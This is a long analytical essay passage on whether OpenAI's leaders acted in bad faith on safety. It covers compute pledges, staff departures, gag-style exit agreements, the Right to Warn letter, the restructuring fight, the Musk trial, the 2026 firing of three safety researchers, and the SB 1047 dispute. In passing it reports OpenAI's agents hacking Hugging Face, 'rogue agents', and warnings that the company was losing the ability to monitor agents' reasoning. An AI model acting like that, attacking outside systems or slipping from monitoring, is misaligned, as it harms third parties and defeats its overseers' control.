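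Altman has since told the *New Yorker* more bluntly that much of traditional AI safety doesn't fit his "vibes", according to Tech Brew. If he already felt this way in July 2023, his company promised a fifth of its compute to research he didn't much believe in. He could have told the team and the public that the plan had changed if he only came to this view later. He and Brockman gave their account only after Leike had resigned and complained.

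Showing that the executives deceived themselves would require knowing what they told themselves when they refused the requests. OpenAI's claim that the pledge covered the whole company offers a fairly clean test. If the leaders already described the 20% that way in their emails from July 2023, they were being honest and the announcement was badly worded. If they came up with that reading only after people began to complain, they were rationalizing if they believed it and acting in bad faith if they didn't.

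Records of how OpenAI treated other teams would help too, because a real shortage would have hurt them all. If product teams usually got the extra chips they asked for, and with less justification, OpenAI was applying the kind of double standard that people in Kunda's caffeine experiment applied to a study they disliked. Even then, a company can have an honest reason to favour the products that pay for its chips.

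Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never returned to work after Altman came back, which left the team with nobody who had enough standing to win an argument about compute. On this account, the team may have suffered mainly because it was on the losing side of a power struggle. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge, and a later change of mind can't explain the shortage.

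### Departures and a "chilling effect"

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo said that they hadn't coordinated and that it was "just people sort of individually giving up". He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and wasn't ready for it.

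Losing 14 people out of 30 within months would seriously weaken most research groups. But the numbers are an estimate by Kokotajlo, who had left in April, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how many other researchers quit OpenAI that year or how many people it hired for safety work. They also leave out the staff who work on the safety of current models, whom he acknowledged. If OpenAI was shifting its effort from distant dangers to present ones, as Altman and Brockman had more or less said, this group would probably shrink even if the company cared about safety as much as ever.

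The day after Goldman's article appeared, OpenAI sent her a statement saying it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. The statement, as she reports it, includes no different count. OpenAI had also set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it had appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board.

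Kokotajlo's second charge is more relevant to self-deception than the head count is. He described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence on what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also cited limits on publishing among his reasons for leaving that October.

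In Kunda's account, people persuade themselves by searching selectively for reasons. An organisation could get a similar result even if nobody in it did this. If lobbyists discourage papers about danger, researchers will write fewer of them, and anyone who reads the company's research will see less evidence of danger than its staff could have found. Executives who later consulted that research could weigh it fairly and still be too confident.

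But Goldman reports no example of a paper that OpenAI blocked or weakened. Companies also have ordinary reasons to review what their staff publish, such as protecting trade secrets, and a paper on how AI could help someone build a weapon might be dangerous to publish. Checking for bias would require comparing the papers OpenAI held back with those it released. If it held back alarming and reassuring papers about equally often, the review was probably not biased.

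### What Saunders told the Senate

Saunders testified on 17 September 2024 and relied more on what he had seen himself. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous capabilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He feared it would miss something dangerous in a future model.

Saunders's most specific charge was that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4, though the company claimed publicly to take security seriously. A foreign government with one agent among those engineers could have stolen them too.

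If he is right, OpenAI's conduct fell well short of its public statements. That could be bad faith, but it could also be neglect by a company that had grown very quickly and kept putting off a tedious job. To call it rationalization, one would have to know whether anyone had reported the weaknesses and what answer they got. "We'll fix it after the launch" would suggest a different state of mind from "our security is fine", particularly if the person who said the second had just seen the report.

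Saunders said he resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". He thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving, but he and other former employees doubted it would improve in time. He said the whole industry had an incentive to put speed first, and he asked Congress for independent testing and legal protection for whistleblowers. His argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's leaders being insincere, since sincere leaders would also face the incentives he describes.

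### The fight over non-profit control

By 2025 the dispute had moved from budgets to who controlled the company. NBC San Diego reported that OpenAI's non-profit was the controlling shareholder of its business, and that a restructuring plan would have made the non-profit a separate entity. Investors led by SoftBank had agreed to put in $40 billion, but OpenAI had to complete the restructuring by the end of the year to get the full amount.

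On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept a brief opposing the change. They included Kokotajlo and Saunders, and most had worked on safety or policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that they accused OpenAI in the brief of betraying the mission that had attracted them. According to The Decoder, some staff had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted the non-profit's oversight. If so, OpenAI's promises had already helped it attract or keep researchers who might otherwise have gone to its rivals.

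Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in his own declaration. He wrote that OpenAI had used its Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", while the Charter did not really limit the company's growth or its pursuit of AGI. The restructuring plan had further convinced him that the Charter and the mission were "used all along as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public".

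The term "smoke screen" is an accusation of bad faith, because people put up smoke screens on purpose. Markov was claiming that the people who invoked the Charter knew it would not restrain them.

Markov drew this conclusion from OpenAI's exit contracts, which restricted what departing staff could say. Altman had denied knowing about a key provision, but documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov inferred that Altman had lied to employees about the contracts and was therefore probably lying about other important things, including how sincerely OpenAI was committed to the Charter. The last step is weak, because someone might lie about an embarrassing contract and still believe in the company's mission. The words "all along" are even harder to support, because they concern what OpenAI's leaders intended years earlier, and Altman's 2015 email to Musk is some evidence against them.

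Markov may be right that the Charter didn't constrain any of OpenAI's decisions, but that could happen without a plan to deceive. Leaders could sincerely admire the Charter and quote it to new recruits, yet never let it change a decision. They would be rationalizing, but to a researcher at the company they would look the same as leaders who used the Charter as a facade.

Markov had interests on both sides. He was working at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI shares, which would lose value if Musk won.

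OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same", and that it was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a public purpose alongside profit. It pointed out that Anthropic and xAI already had this structure. It didn't directly address what Markov had said about Altman. The judge later refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and didn't help with the legal questions she was then deciding.

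Twelve days after the brief, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, published an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware on a website called Not For Private Gain. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), the signatories argued that OpenAI's non-profit had a legal duty to the public and would violate it by giving up control over how the company developed AGI. They argued that the change would also remove the two attorneys general's power to oversee the company on the public's behalf. They asked the attorneys general to halt the restructuring, demand more information and make sure that the non-profit stayed in control.

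They also reminded the attorneys general that in 2023 OpenAI's leaders had emphasised that these safeguards kept the company focused on its long-term mission. This comes close to the fourth indicator, a company that sets a standard and then drops it once it becomes expensive. OpenAI did announce the change, which suggests an honest revision. But it proposed removing the safeguards when billions of dollars depended on their removal, and the safeguards existed to protect the mission from that sort of pressure.

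Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman later defended the shift towards profit in court, testifying that it was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. If AGI cost far more than the founders had imagined, a sincere leader might well have decided that a non-profit couldn't build it. But the letter disputed that investors had to be free of the non-profit's control, and the need for money does not show that they did.

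OpenAI partly backed down in May 2025, when it announced, after talks with both attorneys general, that the non-profit would keep control. Later that year it converted its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* describes. The retreat suggests that OpenAI's founding commitments could still restrain it, at least when public officials had the power to enforce them. It is unclear how much the non-profit's control matters in practice. Tech Brew reports claims that Altman's allies now fill the board that can dismiss him, and that insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company.

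### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. ABC News reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Even so, several former OpenAI employees testified about how the company had treated safety.

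Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified on 7 May that she had watched the company become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). After the board crisis, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. She thought it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work. Campbell was also one of the twelve signers of the 2025 brief, so her testimony restates an earlier complaint under oath.

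Campbell gave one example of OpenAI's own procedure failing. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI should get into the habit of following its safety procedures before it had a model that was. Her account leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI knowingly let Microsoft go ahead with the release.

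She conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. They also asked about money, and the two reports give different parts of her answer. In one, she accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI. In the other, she said that large amounts of computing power were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

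She could consistently believe both. OpenAI's mission was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and under its Charter it might have done this by helping somebody else build AGI first. Much of the dispute about OpenAI's change of direction is over whether the mission requires OpenAI to build AGI itself. If it does, the products, the investors and the restructuring are all ways of paying for the mission, but otherwise they need some other justification.

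Other witnesses questioned Altman's honesty. Murati, who briefly replaced him as chief executive, said in recorded testimony that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). According to Kahn, she was also one of the executives involved in refusing compute to the Superalignment team, so the people who questioned Altman's honesty did not all side with that team over compute. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

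If Murati and McCauley are right, it is more plausible that Altman said some things in bad faith as chief executive. But he could have misled colleagues about many things and still meant what he said about safety. We also learn little from their testimony about the hundreds of other people who worked on OpenAI's products, most of whom had no part in these quarrels.

Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reports that several of OpenAI's witnesses disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. One of them, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting when he questioned Musk's own commitment to AI safety.

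On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors "did not rule on the merits", Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict left in place the 2025 restructuring, which Musk had asked the court to undo. He promised to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

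## Exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

Markov based his accusation against Altman on the exit agreements OpenAI gave departing staff. Those agreements also affect how to read the public record before May 2024, because people who signed them promised never to criticise the company.

### How the exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's staff had a lot to lose because technology companies pay employees partly in equity. Business Insider explains that employees accept relatively low starting salaries in return for this equity, which often makes up most of their pay and can eventually be worth millions of dollars. They earn it gradually, and most people think of the part they have already earned, called "vested" equity, as theirs.

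OpenAI's papers put a condition on it:

1. When someone left, OpenAI sent a separation letter. To keep her vested equity, she had to sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, within 60 days. Hasnain quotes this part of the letter from Vox's second report.
2. The agreement contained a non-disparagement clause that forbade her to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life.
3. It also covered its own existence, so she would break it by telling anyone that she had signed it. Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduces Piper's description of both clauses.
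4. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, she could lose all her vested equity.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by aysja (2024) on the forum LessWrong, adds that the agreements prohibited anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation. The company could threaten to stop a person from selling their equity as well as to take it back. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, someone who had signed and left years earlier could still have most of her savings at risk.

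The secrecy clause protected the rest of the arrangement. A researcher with a job offer from OpenAI couldn't hear about the terms from people who had left, and someone leaving couldn't easily find out whether anyone had ever refused. The blogger Zvi (2024) writes in *OpenAI* that nobody had refused until Kokotajlo did. The claim is plausible because anyone who hadn't signed would have been free to reveal the terms, though Zvi almost certainly didn't ask every former employee.

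Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. He said the exit paperwork was meant to stop him from speaking negatively about the company, and he considered that unethical. VentureBeat reports that he chose to give up his vested equity so he could criticise OpenAI.

Before then, few former employees complained about safety at OpenAI, but this was weak evidence that they were satisfied, because a worried person with $2 million in shares would also have kept quiet. The agreements also distorted what outsiders heard, since former staff remained free to praise the company.

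### Apology and release

Altman apologised on X the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the post.

Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat could still have worked, because a company doesn't need to carry out such a threat while everyone signs and keeps quiet.

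Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published documents that made his account and Altman's harder to believe. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day demand, and Altman had signed incorporation papers on 10 April 2023.

Executives sign many long documents without reading them closely, so Altman may have been telling the truth. This excuse works less well for Kwon, because the letter stated the demand plainly. If either man knew about the provision and denied it, he was acting in bad faith. If neither knew, they were careless about something that mattered a great deal to their staff. Rationalization doesn't describe either case well, because neither man tried to justify the provision in his apology, on safety or any other grounds.

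On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the language from its exit papers and to release former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that Kwon said OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused.

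These terms let Kokotajlo keep the shares he had expected to lose, but the exception left some other people bound. In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the former employee. Outsiders generally don't know who has such a clause.

### What the signatories argued

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They began by saying that AI could bring unprecedented benefits, and that its risks ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They were hopeful that scientists, policymakers and the public could help to reduce these risks. They thought the companies would get in the way, for the following reasons:

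1. AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and special governance structures of their own design are not enough to change this.
2. The companies know a great deal that the public doesn't about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with anyone else.
3. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
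4. Confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The 2023 board crisis is decent evidence for the first step. OpenAI's non-profit board was a structure of this kind, and Altman returned at the urging of investors including Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI made concessions on non-profit control in 2025, but only after talks with two attorneys general, the sort of outside oversight the signatories wanted.

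The GPT-4 release in India that Campbell described in court illustrates the fourth step, because a company can break its own safety procedure without breaking any law. An employee who reported such a breach might have had no legal protection.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not prohibit criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
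2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with any of these bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

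The signatories put limits on the fourth principle. They agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. If none existed, staff should remain free to go to the public.

| Employer | Former staff, named | Former staff, anonymous | Current staff, named | Current staff, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
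| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The named current employee was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic and was the only signatory connected to that company. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names. This is consistent with a fear of retaliation, which some signatories said they had, but four people are too few to tell us much about the mood of a whole company. Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI.

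The signatories' argument is about incentives and secrecy, and it would apply to executives who sincerely believe their company is careful as well as to those who don't care. The signatories did not accuse anyone of self-deception or lying. They claimed only that the public couldn't rely on all companies to share information, not that every company would withhold it.

Kokotajlo was blunter when he spoke for himself. He told reporters that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly" and that OpenAI and others had "bought into the 'move fast and break things' approach", according to Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*. People who have bought into an approach usually believe in it, so his charge is closer to misplaced conviction than bad faith. But he was describing how the companies work, and he didn't say they used safety arguments to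 excuse it.

### Objections to the letter

OpenAI's spokespeople agreed with the signatories that debate was crucial and praised the company's safety record, according to Verma and Tiku and to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI gave Goldman almost the same answer to different charges that August, which suggests a stock reply. The reply doesn't commit the company to any of the four principles, although OpenAI had already dropped the threat to vested equity that the first principle addresses.

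The commentator OODA Loop quotes thought such a boast was "easy to say now", while AI tools still lacked the reasoning ability and agency to be truly dangerous. In 2024, those limits also gave sceptics a reason to think the signatories were worrying too early. That reason has been weaker since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

A company could make a more serious objection about trade secrets. Suppose an engineer discovers that a new training method makes it impossible to follow a model's reasoning. She can't explain the danger properly without describing the method, which rivals would want to copy. The third principle would require her to protect it, but the fourth would let her publish it if her internal warnings had failed, and the letter does not define failure. If the board listened to her carefully and disagreed, she might say that the process had failed, and the board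 would dispute that.

The phrase "risk-related" is also broad. The signatories counted inequality and misinformation among the risks of AI, so an employee could describe almost any product decision as a risk. Some disclosures could themselves be dangerous, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons.

The signatories' partial answer was that a company with a trustworthy anonymous channel would give its staff less reason to go to the press, and that the letter's terms would require staff to try the channel first. And if employees may never reveal confidential information, the company alone decides what the public learns about its risks. The objections seem to me to support a narrower definition of risk and an outside body to hear disputes, but not leaving things as they were in 2024.

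### Legal protection since 2024

Lawmakers have mostly chosen narrower definitions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, includes whistleblower provisions. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. A violation could be a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. Including the second kind of violation would help close the gap the signatories had complained about, since an employee would not have to show that anyone had broken an existing law.

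In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which says that insiders lack safe ways to report concerns to the federal government. The letter's fourth principle would also protect people who take their concerns to the public.

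Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two years to the day after the letter. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that it combines whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state rules aimed at AI development. Anyone who wants both whistleblower protections and strong state rules would therefore have to choose between them.

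New York City's council examined its own proposals at the hearing on 5 October 2026. One bill would extend the city's whistleblower protections to employees and some contractors who report AI-related conduct that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety". Another would let members of the public complain about violations of city AI rules and receive 25% of any money the city recovered as a result. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes these bills, none of which had become law.

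The payment would be small for anyone with a lot of equity. A separate bill in the package, on safety checks and shutdown controls, would set a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, a quarter of which is $6,250. A company with hundreds of violations would owe much more, but protection from losing their jobs or shares would matter more to most employees than the reward.

### The researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

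Council members also asked OpenAI about researchers it had just fired. *The Wall Street Journal*, for which Dugan covered the hearing, had earlier reported that OpenAI fired them for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered that she had not been involved and did not know whether they were fired for sharing information. She said she did know that OpenAI had "strong internal policies that protect against retaliation for employees that report safety concerns".

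The detail about rogue agents comes from Dugan's report of the hearing. The *Journal* said in its first report that the researchers had allegedly given confidential company information to an outside AI safety organisation. Zvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI had let METR staff and a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research, work in its offices for six days.

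On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and gave their own accounts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints his post.

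Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the joint letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In the letter, she added that she told the executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

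OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and generally kept individual employment matters private. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the full statement.

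OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism from these people. Balesni had posted that he thought AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't fire them simply for speaking out. But the company could still have stopped tolerating criticism when it became more damaging, after the hack drew the attention of reporters and lawmakers.

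Both sides could also be partly right, because a company that is annoyed with someone may look harder for violations and find real ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 for alleged leaking, said that after he sent board members a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient", OpenAI searched his digital records and found he had shared a brainstorming document on safety. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that sharing such documents was normal. In Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, OpenAI says only that it disagrees with many of his claims about its work.

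The best test would be to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who had done similar things. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If colleagues who had never criticised the company kept their jobs after comparable lapses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The managers might still have believed it, since people who already distrust an employee can easily see a mistake as a betrayal. If OpenAI would have fired anyone for the same conduct, its explanation is probably honest. OpenAI hasn't published the details needed to tell, and it may have legal reasons not to.

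The three researchers asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, to support open discussion with other safety researchers and to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. OpenAI said it agreed, but Zvi points out that it would have said so in any case. A better indication will be whether OpenAI grants their request for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The second principle of the 2024 letter assumed that employees would have some such organisation to turn to, and Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over their dealings with one. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

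Zvi also noticed that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the firings, while most outsiders who discussed them believed the researchers. The staff may have known something that justified the decision, or they may have feared being fired next, as Wang warned they could be. AI company staff do sometimes speak up in large numbers. After the Hugging Face hack, Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. Some of the rest presumably disagreed with it, but nobody can tell how many would have signed if signing hadn't put their jobs at risk.

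## Whether OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in good faith

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have set safety rules for the largest AI models and protected staff who told the state about dangers. OpenAI opposed it. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that the company's complaints about the bill "are not constructive and don't seem in good faith".

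Outsiders can check this charge more easily than most, because OpenAI and the two former employees wrote down their reasons one day apart and the bill is public.

### What the bill required

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that Wiener's bill was still changing that week, with amended versions dated 19 and 22 August. Legislators passed the later version at the end of the month. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models retrained for more than $10 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

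A developer would have had five main duties:

1. Before training a model, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. It had to publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and dangerous details, and follow it as written.
2. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.
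3. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. A senior executive also had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.
4. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.
5. It could not stop or punish employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

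Companies would have written their own protocols. If something went wrong, a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' protocols.

A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. But these penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to stop before anyone had been hurt.

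### Two letters

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by Jason Kwon. Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but thought the federal government should regulate them. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the two legislative chambers.

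| Kwon's objection | Saunders and Kokotajlo's reply |
|---|---|
| AI that helps people make weapons is a national security matter. Federal agencies have the expertise, and states would compete with them for scarce experts. | Existing and proposed federal measures do not protect whistleblowers, or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. |
| A single federal policy is better than a patchwork of state laws. | Congress has said it is unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. If it ever does, federal law can override California's. |
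| Companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, which has also issued an executive order on AI. | The bill mostly covers the same ground, but would make companies show that they are keeping their word. |
| The bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. | The bill applies to anyone doing business in California, wherever they are. OpenAI gave the same warning about the European Union's AI Act, and it did not come true. |

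Wiener complained that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the protocols, the attorney general's powers and a new state board, but only to argue that a state shouldn't be in charge of such things. He didn't discuss the audits, penalties, 72-hour deadline or whistleblower protections, and he didn't ask for amendments. But he thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussions, so OpenAI may have raised more detailed objections in private.

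Saunders and Kokotajlo's reply about companies leaving the state is also incomplete, because it doesn't address a warning Kwon had quoted from a member of Congress that companies might "simply not release models in California". A company that did this would give up a large market, but it would also be out of the law's reach. Moving to Texas would have achieved little for a company that still wanted Californian customers, since the bill's definition of a developer doesn't depend on where the company is.

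### The argument for bad faith

The charge of bad faith rests on three claims about OpenAI:

1. Altman had repeatedly asked for AI regulation.
2. SB 1047 mostly required OpenAI to do things it had already promised to do.
3. OpenAI knew that the federal measures it preferred were no substitute for the bill.

Altman had asked for regulation, including in testimony to Congress in 2023. The two men also quoted his 2015 email to Musk about "aggressively" supporting it, but that was a private pitch for a project that didn't exist yet, and it is weak evidence of what he thought nine years later. Someone can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. Windows Central quotes Altman as saying he had pushed for an agency to handle the biggest questions because, if legislators wrote the rules into law, "in 12 months, it will all be written wrong".

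A person with that view could honestly oppose a detailed state law. But SB 1047 partly addressed the worry about outdated rules, because companies could revise their protocols and a state agency would update the definition of a covered model every year. Kwon didn't raise that worry, so Altman's preference for an agency may have had little to do with OpenAI's decision.

The claim about existing promises is also largely true. OpenAI already had a voluntary policy, its Preparedness Framework, for testing models and responding to dangerous results. In a July letter to a California legislator, Anthropic (2024) described the protocols in the bill as broadly similar to OpenAI's policy and its own. It added that 16 companies had committed at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such policies.

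But it matters a lot whether a promise is enforceable. Saunders and Kokotajlo said the release of GPT-4 in India violated OpenAI's internal safety procedures. If SB 1047 had been in force and had covered GPT-4, and those procedures had been part of OpenAI's protocol, OpenAI would have had a legal duty to follow them. An auditor could have reported the breach and the attorney general could have gone to court, although OpenAI would probably have paid no penalty, since nobody suggests that the release hurt anyone. Under a voluntary policy, OpenAI could decide for itself how serious the breach was.

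Saunders and Kokotajlo saw this as the point of the bill, and thought OpenAI's opposition raised questions about how strong its commitments were. But even a company that intended to keep every promise could reasonably fear a lawsuit over a sentence that its own staff read in two different ways. Anthropic told the legislator that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining its own safety policy, and that applying it to a product for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities".

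That fear would have been a good reason to ask for clearer wording or narrower enforcement. Kwon asked for neither in OpenAI's letter to Wiener, so if legal risk was the company's main concern, he was giving Wiener other reasons. This would be bad faith even if he believed what he wrote about national security, because national security would not be why OpenAI opposed the bill.

Kwon's lack of detail may be innocent, since someone who thinks states should not regulate frontier models at all has little reason to suggest improvements to a state bill. He would still have objected on those grounds if the bill had given companies 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours.

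The accusation therefore depends mainly on what OpenAI thought of the federal alternatives. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that these were clearly no substitute for SB 1047 and that "OpenAI knows as much". They didn't cite a memo or a conversation, and seem to have inferred that OpenAI knew this because it was obvious to them.

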